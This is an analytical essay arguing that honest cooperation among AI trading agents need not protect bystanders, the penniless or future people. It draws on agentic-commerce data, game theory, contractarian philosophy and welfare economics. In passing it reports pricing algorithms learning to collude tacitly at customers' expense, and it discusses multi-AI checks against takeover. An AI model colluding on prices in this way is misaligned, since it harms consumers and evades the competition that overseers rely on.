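# Why cooperation among AI agents need not protect people outside the market

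## Trade among AI agents and the people outside it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or firm over many steps with little supervision. In a market, those steps are searching, negotiating, buying and selling. An agent shopping for a washing machine chooses one, negotiates the delivery date and pays, whereas a chatbot might recommend a few models and leave the buying to its user. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe how agents might shop and bargain for people, and point out that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms.

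Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most AI agents to act as proxies for a particular person or group. One of their examples is an agent that hunts for scarce event tickets. By getting a ticket for its user, the agent may leave a rival without a seat.

### How far agent trade had come by late 2026

Trade of this kind barely existed when the year began. Vorniceanu (2026), in *The road to agentic commerce*, cited the research firm Forrester's view that payments by agents were still a goal, because a person had to step in before any money moved. By the end of November, agents were making small amounts of purchases. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) put the total over the busiest shopping week at about $20 million. That figure covers Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes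 de IA* (2026) compares it with the $40 billion that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier, a ratio of one dollar to two thousand. The comparison omits agent trade that passes through Stripe but not through Link. An estimate by the consultancy Bain, reported in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), is also small, at 0.4 percent of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2 percent of their value.

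Purchases by agents grew very fast, from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent completes from finding the product to paying for it, and on Forter's own merchant network these ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Sources also disagree about the size of a typical order. Forter puts the average agent order at $218, against $98 for a direct purchase, while Bain's two percentages imply that agents' transactions were worth about half the average. Forter's figures cover only its own merchants and Bain's are estimates for the whole world, which may explain the gap.

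People also kept some control over their agents' spending. OpenAI launched a wallet for its agents on 13 November, and MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports that the user has to confirm every purchase. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

Most of this trade consists of agents buying from ordinary shops. Mastercard's management treats trade between machines as a separate line of business, as The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports. The best available indication of its size is probably the data firm Allium's count of payments that agents made on blockchains. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* gives the total for the third quarter of 2026 as 68.3 million payments worth $3.7 million, or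 about five cents each. An economy in which agents trade mainly with other agents is still a forecast.

### The agent economy and the hope attached to it

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out that forecast in the most detail. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents transact with one another. Research agents might pay for access to laboratory tools and data, and a robot might pay another robot nearby to do a job for it. In another example, two travellers each send an agent to book the same accommodation for the same dates, and a third agent handles the booking. One traveller cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The two agents bid, one gives way, and the winner pays the loser for the concession. The loser's agent can then spend that money on something its user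 wants more.

A sandbox in this sense can be more or less "permeable", the paper's word for how much events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues worry about financial contagion, such as a crash among agents that spreads to everyone else, and they suggest that the gravest risk of a permeable sandbox may be that agents displace human jobs and deepen inequality. Agents in a completely sealed sandbox could not harm anyone outside it, but the sandbox would also be useless, as they write, because people want agents to get them real rooms, deliveries and research. The connection to the human economy that makes trade among agents useful also allows it to have side effects on people outside the sandbox.

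The hope is that prices, contracts and reputation in such markets might make agents behave well without anyone designing ethics into them.

A price makes an agent take account of what others want. Neither holiday agent needs to care about the other traveller, because the payment for giving way already reflects that traveller's wishes. A contract penalizes breaking a promise. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which learning programs cooperated better once they could write formal contracts. They also describe looser arrangements, which economists call relational contracts, where no court enforces the terms and each side keeps to them because the future relationship is worth more than a quick gain.

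Reputation extends this cooperation to strangers. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues sketch, a seller's agent holds a certificate of its record, cryptographically signed by a marketplace, and a buyer's agent checks the signature before dealing with it. An agent that cheats loses future business with everyone who reads the record. On this account, a good reputation is worth more to an agent in the long run than anything it could gain immediately by selfishness or deceit. The mechanism has known weaknesses even among traders. Hadfield and Koh report a theoretical result that cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their own records.

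Neither paper leaves everything to the market. Tomašev and colleagues make their hope conditional on the right institutions, and they recommend liability rules and layers of oversight. Hadfield and Koh stress that voluntary trade already presupposes the law of property, contract and agency. The strong version of the hope, in which good incentives between traders replace ethics, goes further than either paper. It is still worth testing on its own because it is tempting. The incentives are easy to set up, and nobody has to agree on what ethics requires.

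### Five terms

*Reciprocity* means treating others well because they can return the benefit or punish you for withholding it. A café owner, for example, avoids overcharging a regular because the regular could easily go to the café across the road.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a trade that falls on someone who did not agree to the trade and is not reflected in the price. For example, when a bar sells drinks until three in the morning, the noise keeps the family upstairs awake.

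*Purchasing power* is how much a person can pay, regardless of what they need or want. A man with two dollars and a toothache has two dollars of purchasing power, no matter how much the tooth hurts.

An *endowment* is the goods, skills and rights that a person has before trading. One person may have a plumber's skills and a van, while her neighbour has neither.

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. If a girl has all ten sweets and wants every one, that division is Pareto efficient, because giving her brother any of them would make her worse off.

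That last term is easy to misread, because "efficient" sounds like praise. It is central to economics because of two theorems about an idealised market that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu described in the 1950s. Hadfield and Koh state both in their September 2025 version: competitive trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, and a society can reach any Pareto efficient outcome through trade if it first redistributes endowments in a suitable way. They add that agents push real markets towards this ideal by making search and comparison easy. If the agents succeeded completely, no one could gain further without a loss to someone else, which is compatible with one child holding all the sweets. The model also assumes that trades have no externalities, so it leaves out the family above the bar.

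### Three kinds of outsider

An outsider is anyone who is affected by a trade but takes no part in it and cannot reward or punish the traders. In the holiday booking, for example, suppose the accommodation is a flat in a seaside town and the agents behave perfectly, bidding honestly, paying promptly and describing the view accurately.

Some people have nothing to sell. A man in the town needs somewhere to live but has no savings, no property and no work that anyone will pay for. The flat goes to visitors because they can pay. His need is greater than theirs, but it doesn't affect the price because he has no money to bid. Having nothing to sell is a different problem from lacking an AI agent. A retired doctor who refuses to use an agent still has her pension and can book a room by telephone.

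Others are *bystanders*, people alive now who are affected by a side effect of the trade. The woman in the flat below hears a new party of guests every weekend. She may be richer than any of them, but the noise is an externality, and the booking agents have no reason to ask her about it. She might offer the owner money to stop letting the flat, a kind of bargain the economist Ronald Coase made famous, but the costs of arranging it (transaction costs) often prevent it.

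*Future people* are the third kind. If enough such bookings pay for building on the dunes, somebody born in 2090 will inherit a coast without dunes. Unlike the neighbour, people who do not yet exist cannot even complain, let alone pay or sue, and no improvement in communication between agents will change that.

These kinds of outsider overlap, and a person is an outsider only in relation to a particular trade. The penniless man may also live next door to the party flat and be harmed in both ways. The woman downstairs becomes a participant when she books a holiday of her own, and her stay may then disturb the people living next door.

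Tomašev and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They discuss the distribution of "bads" as well as goods, and their examples of externalities are the carbon footprint of running agents and the local consequences of what agents do for their users. Their main proposal for fairness, though, is an auction taken from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, which the agents use to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data sets or priority in a queue. The auction succeeds if, when the bidding ends, no user prefers another user's bundle and leftover currency to their own.

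Giving everyone the same starting budget addresses unequal endowments, at least for the resources in the auction. A rich user's agent cannot simply outbid a poor user's, although the paper acknowledges that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly. Someone with nothing to sell would gain a good deal from such a budget, but only with an agent to spend it. The auction assumes that everyone whose preferences count takes an active part, and the paper acknowledges that people who lack an agent, or do not want one in these markets, will probably need additional mechanisms.

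The scheme works less well for bystanders and future people. The envy test compares only the bundles that bidders end up with, and the neighbour's lost sleep isn't part of any bundle. As a user, she could have a fair share of computing power and pass the test while still losing sleep. An auction that gives one budget to each present user also has no budget for someone born in 2090.

### People inside the market who get a bad deal

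A fourth group, people who take part in the trade but get a bad deal, is easy to confuse with outsiders. In the holiday example, this is the traveller whose cheap agent pays too much for a damp room.

There is plenty of evidence about people who take part in the market, as users of agents or as customers. Both papers on agent economies cite bargaining experiments in which stronger agents won better terms for their users, and Hadfield and Koh quote the finding of "large disparities" between agents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial, agents haggled on behalf of the company's own staff. In a Visa test described by iProUP, 22 agents shopped for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57 percent of the purchases matched what the user needed. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that the retailer Target has changed its terms so that anything an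 agent buys counts as authorised by the shopper. This leaves the shopper responsible for the agent's mistakes. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This harms the sellers' customers, who are part of the market even though they are outside the algorithms' cooperation.

Customers have some power over the people they deal with. The traveller with the damp room can ask for a refund, post a review, switch to a better agent or stay at home next year. These remedies may be weak, and a buyer who never notices the overcharge won't use them. Still, when an agent serves its user badly, the incentives that trade is supposed to supply have failed, and better agents or tougher consumer law could repair them. The neighbour's case is different because those incentives may be working perfectly. Even if Visa's 57 percent rose to 100 and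 every traveller got the right room, her sleep would not improve.

A study of how trade among AI agents affects outsiders has to include someone outside the deal and record what happens to them. Agents treating their partners well is no evidence that outsiders are safe, and a study in which they cheat each other is poor evidence that trade harms outsiders.

### The exact claim

The claim is that even if every agent keeps its promises to every trading partner, the incentives that traders give one another need not protect outsiders. Trade often helps people who have no part in it. An agent that shortens a delivery route to save its client fuel also reduces traffic on the streets along the way, and a landlord who wants good reviews may ban parties for the sake of other guests, which also spares the downstairs neighbour the noise. But the neighbour's benefit is a by-product, and if the best-paying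 guests wanted parties, the same incentives would favour allowing them.

"Incentives that traders give one another" should also be read strictly. It excludes noise fines and pollution taxes, which are incentives too, but which a public authority has to decide to impose. A traveller may also tell her agent to avoid party flats out of decency, or a developer may train agents to weigh harm to strangers. All of this is compatible with the claim, which is only that such protection has to come from something other than the traders' wish to keep each other's business.

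Because the claim is modest, one clear case in which the traders deal honestly and someone outside the market loses is enough to establish it. Examples of outsiders who did well would not refute it; a defender of the strong hope would have to give a general reason why whatever benefits the traders must also be safe for everyone else. Only evidence can show how often outsiders lose, and how much, and most of them could do fine even if the claim is true.

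## Why reciprocity gives traders no reason to protect outsiders

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that AI systems could control one another, much as institutions already do. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book about voluntary cooperation, turns this idea into a general plan for living with many artificial minds. It argues that civilization is already a superintelligence, because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions. It also considers civilization aligned with human interests, because civilization increasingly runs on voluntary exchange, which leaves each party better off by its own standards. It concludes that people should admit many AIs with different goals to this existing arrangement, rather than build a single supreme AI and hope to give it good values.

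The chapter's model is the US Constitution, which set institutions against each other and gave each official no more power than the job required. In a world of many small players, no AI could simply take what it wanted. It would have to trade, which would give it a stake in the rules that make trade possible. An AI that wants more resources would then be no danger, and the chapter concludes that "we need not worry about" the goals of AIs in such a world. Even if machines come to outdo humans at everything, they may still gain from trading with humans because of comparative advantage. A party that is better at every task still benefits from concentrating on some tasks and buying the rest from others.

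This is a serious proposal for preventing one AI from taking over, but the case of animals shows a difficulty with it. Foresight Institute attributes human atrocities against animals to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species, and adds that humans, unlike animals, have a chance to settle boundaries with the intelligences they create. Farmers and hens presumably have no such arrangement because farmers can take the eggs without one. Comparative advantage doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that trading with a weaker party is better than leaving it alone, and farmers can also take from the hens without trading.

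The chapter's voluntary order can fairly be read as forbidding harm to people without their consent, because the chapter names involuntary interaction as the real danger. But someone has to enforce that prohibition, and the enforcers here are the players themselves, who hold each other in check. They have an obvious reason to act against whoever threatens them, but it is much less obvious that they have one when the injured person can't hold anyone in check.

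### Two traders and a bystander

Suppose that agent A lets out a flat in a seaside town and agent B books it every weekend for parties of guests. Each agent can cooperate, by delivering what it promised, or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points that week. If both cheat, each earns 1. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and its partner gets 0. In a single week, an agent earns more by cheating whatever its partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner cheats. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of temptation in game theory.

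Repeated dealing changes the result, because each agent can threaten to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. How well this threat works depends on how much the agents value later weeks. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a point next week is worth 0.9 points this week. A low δ can represent impatience or a high chance that the dealings will soon end anyway.

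An agent that always cooperates with a cooperative partner can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that cheats today collects 5 once and 1 every week afterwards:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Agents that value next week at least half as much as this week gain nothing by cheating, even if neither cares about the other.

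Suppose a woman, C, lives downstairs. Every week that both agents keep their word, the guests arrive and she loses 10 points' worth of sleep. If either agent cheats, no guests come and she loses nothing.

| What the agents do | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | −10 | −4 |
| One cheats | 5 or 0 | 0 or 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both cheat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The condition for cooperation is still δ ≥ 1/2, and it would be the same if C lost 1,000 points instead of 10. Yet when A and B go from cheating each other to trusting each other, the total for all three falls from 2 to minus 4. The total is highest when one agent cheats the other. The argument does not depend on these totals, which some may reject because one of C's points may not be worth one of A's. C is 10 points worse off however one compares her with the agents.

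Patience makes things worse for C. At a δ of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 to each agent and cheating is worth 14, so the arrangement is very secure. C's losses, discounted in the same way, come to 100. Better contracts and more reliable records would make the arrangement even more secure. Requiring Pareto efficiency would not protect C either. Joint cooperation is Pareto efficient even with C included, unless she can pay the agents to stop, because every other row of the table leaves A or B with less than 3.

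A cost to the agents would help C. Suppose that each week of joint cooperation costs A an extra amount p, whatever the source. A then earns 3 − p by cooperating, and its condition becomes δ ≥ (2 + p)/4. With p at 1, A needs a δ of at least 3/4. With p at 2, it needs a δ of 1, meaning no discounting at all, so cooperation ends for any real agent. If B can pay A to put up with the cost, p has to reach 4, the two agents' combined gain from cooperating, before cooperation ends. A corrective charge is one possible source of p. Defenders of reciprocity have proposed several others, and each protects C to the extent that it raises the cost to A or B of harming her.

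### Hume and Gauthier on people without power

David Hume described something close to C's position in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He held that justice exists because it is useful in preserving social order, which brings happiness and security. He argued that rules of property give way in a famine, when people may divide up the bread by force without committing a crime. He then imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment.

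In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier reads Hume as holding that people owe justice only to members of a society of rough equals, meaning those who can make others feel their resentment. Those who lack this power must obey the stronger side and keep their possessions only by its permission. Their only check on its "lawless will" is its "compassion and kindness". Hume did think that humanity required the strong to treat the weak gently, but this treatment depends on how the strong happen to feel, and the weak cannot insist on it.

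Two centuries later, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to base all of morality on mutual benefit. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is a work of contractarianism, which justifies moral rules by showing that people would agree to them. The people in his theory take no interest in one another's welfare and know their own strengths when they bargain. Gauthier argues that each can still expect to do better by keeping to agreed rules than by taking as much as they can every time. He thinks people benefit from becoming reliable because others can partly see what they are like and will admit only reliable people to joint ventures. This reason differs from the threat in the A and B example, but the two arguments agree about who counts. Gauthier concedes that animals, the unborn and people born with disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (p. 268, quoted in Eggers 2017,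 *Applied ethics*).

Eggers also explains why they fall outside. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer lists three things a being needs if others are to have reason to include it: interests, reason and power. Eggers reduces these to power, meaning whether others have anything to fear or gain from the being. Reason matters because a being that can't control its own behaviour can't offer a dependable return, and interests matter for the bargain only if the parties can do something for each other. Thomas Hobbes applied similar reasoning to animals in the seventeenth century. He wrote that a lion may be stronger than a man, but men acting together are stronger than beasts, so he saw no need for men to give up their liberty to kill or subdue them.

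C has interests and reason but no power over A and B, and in the notation above her p is 0.

For predicting traders, it hardly matters whether Gauthier's theory is a good account of right and wrong. It carefully describes what self-interested bargainers have reason to do, though Gauthier would have liked them to do more. Hardly anyone believes that the disabled have no moral claims, so their exclusion may seem to refute him. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, is more cautious, suggesting that the way people neglect the poor and the severely disabled may vindicate Gauthier's honesty, if not his morality.

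### Reputation with people who are watching

Reputation seems to offer C some protection. Game theorists call it indirect reciprocity when a third party rewards good behaviour. Suppose the third party is D, who might do business with A later. If D can punish A for cheating B, perhaps D can also punish A for harming C.

D can respond to how A treats C, an outsider, but may have no reason to. D needs to know whether A will deliver to D, and A's treatment of C is evidence of that only if traders who harm outsiders also tend to cheat their partners.

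Shane Courtland, whose argument Eggers reports, thinks the strong do have a reason not to mistreat the weak. He argues that a strong person has to develop a genuinely cooperative character to keep the trust of other strong people, and that anyone who mistreats the weak shows he lacks one. Courtland cites evidence of a statistical link between violence towards animals and towards humans. He also points out that nobody who had just seen a man tormenting a cat would ask him to stay the night or mind the children.

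Eggers accepts the intuition but doubts that it proves enough. We might keep the man out of the house and still buy his car. The evidence is also weak because it comes from people who grew up being told that cruelty to the weak is wrong. Someone who hurts a cat in such a society has broken a rule he was taught, and that may be what makes him a bad risk. Courtland would need to show that the link also holds among people who were never taught to spare the weak, and such people would be hard to find.

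The argument is weaker still for AI agents. An agent could have an excellent record of keeping contracts but no instructions about noise, and there may be no common trait behind the two. Foresight Institute hopes that open-source agents will be able to inspect one another's code and predict exactly how the other will respond to a proposal. If that works, D can check directly how A treats its partners instead of guessing from how A treats C. Where agents stay opaque, D might still learn something from A's conduct towards strangers, and A would have more reason to treat C well if a study showed that careless agents are careless about everything.

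If D cares about C, it may refuse to deal with A even at a loss to itself. If D would otherwise have dealt with A every week on the same terms, it loses 2 points a week by refusing, the difference between 3 and 1. Cook observes that people who shun the inconsiderate need a powerful altruism to accept this kind of loss. In this example, if D's refusal ends the parties and saves C 10 points, refusing is worthwhile for D only if it gives C's loss at least a fifth of the weight it gives its own. If A carries on with B, D loses 2 points and C gains nothing. A boycott therefore needs enough sympathizers that A loses more from it than it gains from the parties. Such boycotts do happen and can protect people, but they depend on the boycotters' concern for C.

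Traders might also protect C for fear of being next, but only if the line between traders and bystanders is blurry. On Foresight Institute's account, small players come to expect voluntary dealing from one another as a general precedent, and each violation presumably weakens it. Carruthers (1992), in *Contractualism and Animals*, argues similarly that once people deny rights to some human beings, others will be tempted to draw further distinctions, so everybody is safer if all humans have the same rights. He thinks this argument gives no reason to grant animals rights, because the line between humans and other animals is sharp enough to hold. The line between traders and bystanders could be sharp too. In a market where agents carry signed certificates, nobody has to fear that if they tolerate harm to people without certificates, people with certificates will be cheated next.

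Fear of being next is a stronger motive when traders are themselves bystanders part of the time. Suppose that every trader lives below somebody else's party flat and loses 10 points in a fraction q of all weeks. Under a general ban on noisy lettings, each trader would lose 2 points a week but save an average of 10q. Once q passes 1/5, selfish traders would vote for the ban. Self-interest therefore probably protects many ordinary neighbours, which partly supports the hopeful view. Cook, drawing on Peter Vanderschraaf, makes a related argument that self-interested people can agree to support those who currently contribute nothing, because everyone has unproductive spells. Neither argument gives traders a reason to protect someone who is always a bystander. C may benefit if traders word the ban broadly, but they have no reason to do so for her sake.

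According to game theory, patient traders can use reputation to sustain many different customs, including some that protect outsiders, by threatening to cut off anyone who breaks them. Suppose A and B could enforce quiet hours, which would reduce their earnings to 2.5 each and eliminate C's loss. The same threat as before deters cheating on this arrangement when δ is at least 5/8. In a large market where everyone shuns landlords who allow noise, and shuns anyone who deals with them, even a landlord who doesn't care about C has a selfish reason to comply.

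But the threat would sustain the noisy custom just as well, and A and B both earn more under that custom. If they agree to drop quiet hours together, neither has any reason to punish the other. Such an agreement is harder to reach in a big market, so a protective custom may last long after people have forgotten why it began. Reciprocity can keep the custom going, but it doesn't explain why traders would choose it over a more profitable one. The most likely explanation is that somebody cared about C or had the power to make the traders care.

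### Insiders who love or need an outsider

Now suppose the person A acts for cares about C. If A gives C's loss a weight w, where its own losses have a weight of 1, each party reduces A's payoff by 10w, which takes the place of p. At a weight of 1/10, A still cooperates with B if δ is at least 3/4. A weight of 1/5 is enough to make A stop cooperating, which is lower than one might expect.

Philosophers have used the same thought to widen contractarian morality. G. R. Grice argued in 1967 that young children can't bargain for rights, but that adults who care about children will insist on rules to protect them. Stemmer objected that such rules would need an interest shared by every party, and not everyone cares about children, let alone animals. Eggers replies that people can make a deal without sharing an interest. If I want the cherries in your garden and you want the pears in mine, we can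 trade. People who care about children can likewise offer something in exchange for their protection. Eggers concludes that Gauthier and Stemmer exclude so many beings because they assume a very narrow kind of self-interest, which the idea of a contract doesn't require.

In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) agrees that contractarianism can include more than Gauthier allowed, even decent treatment for many animals. How much more depends on who cares about outsiders and what those people can offer. In a note to *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, Cohen (2008) allows for a case where the animals' advocates have too little bargaining power to give the others a reason to agree. Eggers treats the extent of protection as an empirical matter that philosophy can't settle.

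Concern for outsiders, where it exists, can still leave large gaps in their protection. Carruthers describes these gaps for animals. If a dog is protected only by its owner's property rights, strangers may not hurt it, but the owner may. If its protection comes from the distress of animal lovers, cruelty is wrong only where they are likely to find out, and one could answer people who object to factory farms with "If it upsets you, don't think about it". He imagines an astronaut who is leaving the solar system for good and, out of boredom, uses her cat as a dartboard. No one on Earth will ever know or be upset, but it still seems plainly wrong.

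Protection of this sort is also weak when it conflicts with something else. Suppose I am trapped in a mine and your Mercedes blocks the way out. Carruthers thinks I may wreck the car rather than wait five days for you to move it, however much you love it. No parent would accept the same reasoning about a child, so he argues that a society in which children had only their parents' feelings to protect them would be unstable, and that contractors who want stability should give every human being full rights. That seems right for children, whose parents are numerous and usually have something to bargain with. C is worse placed, because even a daughter who loves her dearly can help only if she knows about the noise and has some hold over A or B.

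A's need for C works differently from A's love for her. If A depends on C to clean the flat between bookings, C can refuse to come until the nights are quiet. C is then a trading partner with bargaining power, and reciprocity protects her as it does any other.

### Hypothetical agreement and trustees

Contractarians can also appeal to hypothetical agreement. In modern contract theory, a rule is justified if people would accept it, whether or not they ever meet. Eggers argues that this answers the common objection that contractarianism must exclude babies and comatose patients because they can't consent, since we can ask what they would accept if they could. The same reasoning seems to help C, who would never accept a loss of 10 a week for nothing.

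The outsider can object in the imagined negotiation, but she has nothing to offer. A and B know who they are, so they would hear her objection, ask what she offers in return, and make their agreement without her. Eggers's own analysis explains why, because it holds that people are worth agreeing with only if they can harm or benefit the others.

The result would change if the negotiators chose from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own place in society. If A, B and C each had an equal chance of being any of the three, joint cooperation would be worth −4/3 on average and mutual cheating 2/3, so all would vote against the parties. They would also do so under the test Rawls preferred, which compares how the worst-off fare, because C gets −10 under joint cooperation and the worst-off get 0 under mutual cheating. But real traders know their own positions. The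 veil is meant to make the choice fair, as Cook explains, and A and B may have no moral commitment to fairness.

Some writers propose trustees for outsiders who can't reason or speak. On Nicholas Southwood's view, as Cook describes it, representatives would have the right to reject a principle on behalf of those who can't take part. Cook finds this unsatisfactory because people who need a trustee then have a lower standing than the rest.

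Carruthers more directly attacks the suggestion that some of the people behind Rawls's veil could speak for animals, much as a lawyer might represent a pet dog in a dispute over its dead owner's will. He argues, first, that these trustees would win animals fully equal rights, which is more than most people think animals have. Second, there would be no reason to stop at animals, so micro-organisms, mountains and ancient buildings would get trustees too. Third, the arrangement is arbitrary, since nothing in the theory calls for it and its only purpose is to reach a particular conclusion. It would make morality whatever rational agents would agree to if they already believed that animals matter.

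The complaint about mountains is the easiest to answer, because Stemmer's list limits who can have a trustee. A trustee looks after someone's interests, and a mountain has none. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. Carruthers brought it against a change to Rawls's theory, where C, as a rational adult, already has a place behind the veil. The charge is stronger against a bargain like Gauthier's, where the parties care only for themselves. A and B seem to have no reason to give a seat, let alone a veto, to someone whose job is to cost them money.

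A legislature can appoint a guardian for a child, or an official to speak for the neighbours of holiday flats, without deriving the appointment from a contract between self-interested traders. If C has such a trustee, with a veto that a court will enforce, the parties stop that weekend. But the trustee's power comes from the court, and somebody who cared about people like C had to set up the post.

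### Gauthier's rule against profiting at others' expense

Gauthier does place one limit on his bargainers before they begin. They may not make themselves better off by making other people worse off, except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. He calls this the Lockean proviso, after the philosopher John Locke. It seems at first to protect C outright, since the parties leave A and B 2 points a week better off and her 10 points worse off.

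Gauthier's proviso probably doesn't protect C from the noise. Gauthier judges whether someone is better or worse off by comparing their situation with how they would have fared if the other person had been absent. Without C, A and B would still earn 3 each, so they gain nothing from her being there. If they gave up the bookings for her sake, they would earn only 1 each, so on this reading the exception covers them. The proviso would still stop B's guests from breaking into C's kitchen and eating her food, because that is a gain at her expense.

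Perhaps this reading is too generous to A and B, and a stricter proviso would forbid the noise as well. A and B would still need a reason to obey it. The reason Cook finds in Gauthier is stability: if the strong prey on the weak before bargaining with them, the weak accept out of desperation, and the strong have to keep spending resources on coercion to hold them to the deal. Cohen puts it more simply in a 2008 paper, saying that people would not agree to bargain without fair conditions.

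That gives A and B a good reason for restraint towards anyone whose willing cooperation they want. For example, if C owns the only car park near the flat and they want spaces in it, they have a reason not to keep her awake. But if she owns nothing they need, they have no deal with her to spoil, and the proviso restrains them only if they already think it wrong to harm her.

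## People with nothing to sell

The penniless man in the seaside town has a different problem from the woman downstairs. He can't buy what he needs, even though nobody disturbs him or takes anything from him. A market can work exactly as economists think it should and still leave him in that position.

### The first welfare theorem

The first of Arrow and Debreu's two results, the first welfare theorem, is that competitive trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome. It requires no externalities, a market for everything people care about, and traders too small to influence prices.

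To prove this, suppose some other way of sharing out the economy's goods would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, her new goods must cost more than she could afford, because otherwise she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their present ones, because otherwise they too could have done better. In total, the new goods would cost more than everything in the economy is worth, so the arrangement is impossible.

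The proof takes people's budgets as given, and it works just as well if somebody's budget is too small to live on.

### Markets in which some people starve

Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, point out that standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off, everyone also survives with trade under that assumption. But hardly anyone could live for long on what they own and grow. Coles and Hammond drop the assumption to see what happens to the theory.

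If people starve because of monopolies or other market failures, the remedy may be to make markets work better. But leaving everything to trade is much harder to defend if people can starve even in a market without such failures.

In the main example, farmers grow a single crop by the same method and differ only in how much land they own. Each unit of food takes a fixed amount of land and a fixed amount of labour, and extra labour can't make up for missing land. Suppose a unit of food takes one unit of land and one of labour, and each person needs one unit of food to live and can supply two units of labour. There are 1.5 units of land per person, enough to grow 50 percent more food than everyone needs, but 40 percent of people own no land.

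Working all the land takes 1.5 units of labour per person, but 2 are available. The landless compete for jobs, which pushes wages down until a full day's work buys 1 unit of food, the least anyone can live on. Even then, there is only enough work for three quarters of the population. The remaining quarter, all of them landless, starve. The landless who find work get 1 unit each, and the landowners eat 2.25 on average.

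This outcome is Pareto efficient. All the land is in use, all the food is eaten, and nobody can feed one more person without taking food from someone else. Coles and Hammond prove that, given some technical conditions, the same thing can happen in a much more general economy with many goods. They conclude that starvation of this kind is not a market failure "in any normal sense".

They also show that the starving cannot help themselves by leaving the market and trading with one another. An economy of landless people would have plenty of labour but nowhere to grow anything, so they have no threat to make, like C in the earlier example.

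If labour is even more plentiful, so that self-sufficient landowners can do all the work themselves, the wage falls to zero and only those landowners survive. Cheap AI agents would resemble an increase in the supply of labour, so they could push an economy toward this outcome. The comparison is loose because the model contains no machines.

The paper appeared in a volume honouring the economist Amartya Sen, who explained famines by what people could obtain, not just by how much food there was. A person's "exchange entitlement", in Sen's term, is what they can get in exchange for their labour and possessions. A farm worker can lose his entitlement to food because his wage falls or bread becomes more expensive, even after a normal harvest. Sen applied the idea to the Bengal famine of 1943, and later complained that food policies often failed because they concentrated on total output. Coles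 and Hammond mention that the French official Turgot had blamed the famine of 1770 in the Limousin more on a lack of purchasing power than on a shortage of grain.

Coles and Hammond's model is limited because it is static. People usually weaken over months and often die of disease, and famines develop as prices rise and villagers leave their land. Coles and Hammond expect a dynamic model to lead to much the same conclusions about efficiency, but they did not build one.

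### A household whose wage falls

Suppose a household needs 1 unit of food a day, and its labour used to earn enough to buy 2. AI agents now do the same work for the price of 0.5 units, and no employer will pay a person more than that, so the household can buy only half the food it needs. Nobody has cheated, since the agents do the work they promised and employers pay the wages they agreed to.

The household's old employer saves 1.5 a day. It could give the household the missing 0.5 and still be 1 unit better off than before the agents came. But a Pareto improvement must leave no one worse off than they are now, and the gift would leave the employer 0.5 worse off. The outcome in which the household goes hungry is therefore Pareto efficient. So is the outcome in which the employer feeds it, and the Pareto criterion does not rank one above the other.

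In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) examine three gaps between users: whether they have an AI agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They think agents could also reduce inequality if everyone had them, for instance by comparing prices and filling in forms. But even an agent that negotiates flawlessly can't get this household a wage above 0.5, the best on offer. If benefits are available, an agent that claims them for the household could do more good.

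Sharp and colleagues also discuss the household's underlying difficulty. Agents that can run whole business processes may speed up the shift of income from wages to capital. The evidence they cite from existing AI is mixed. Studies of the whole economy found little change in employment, but studies of industries exposed to AI found less hiring for junior jobs. In some firms, AI tools made less experienced workers more productive. Sharp and colleagues caution that this gain may not last once agents do the work without a person.

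### Harm through prices

The agents harmed the household only by lowering the price of its labour. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*. It differs from noise because someone else gains what the loser loses. When the wage falls by 1.5, the employer gains 1.5, but nobody gains the sleep that C loses to the party upstairs.

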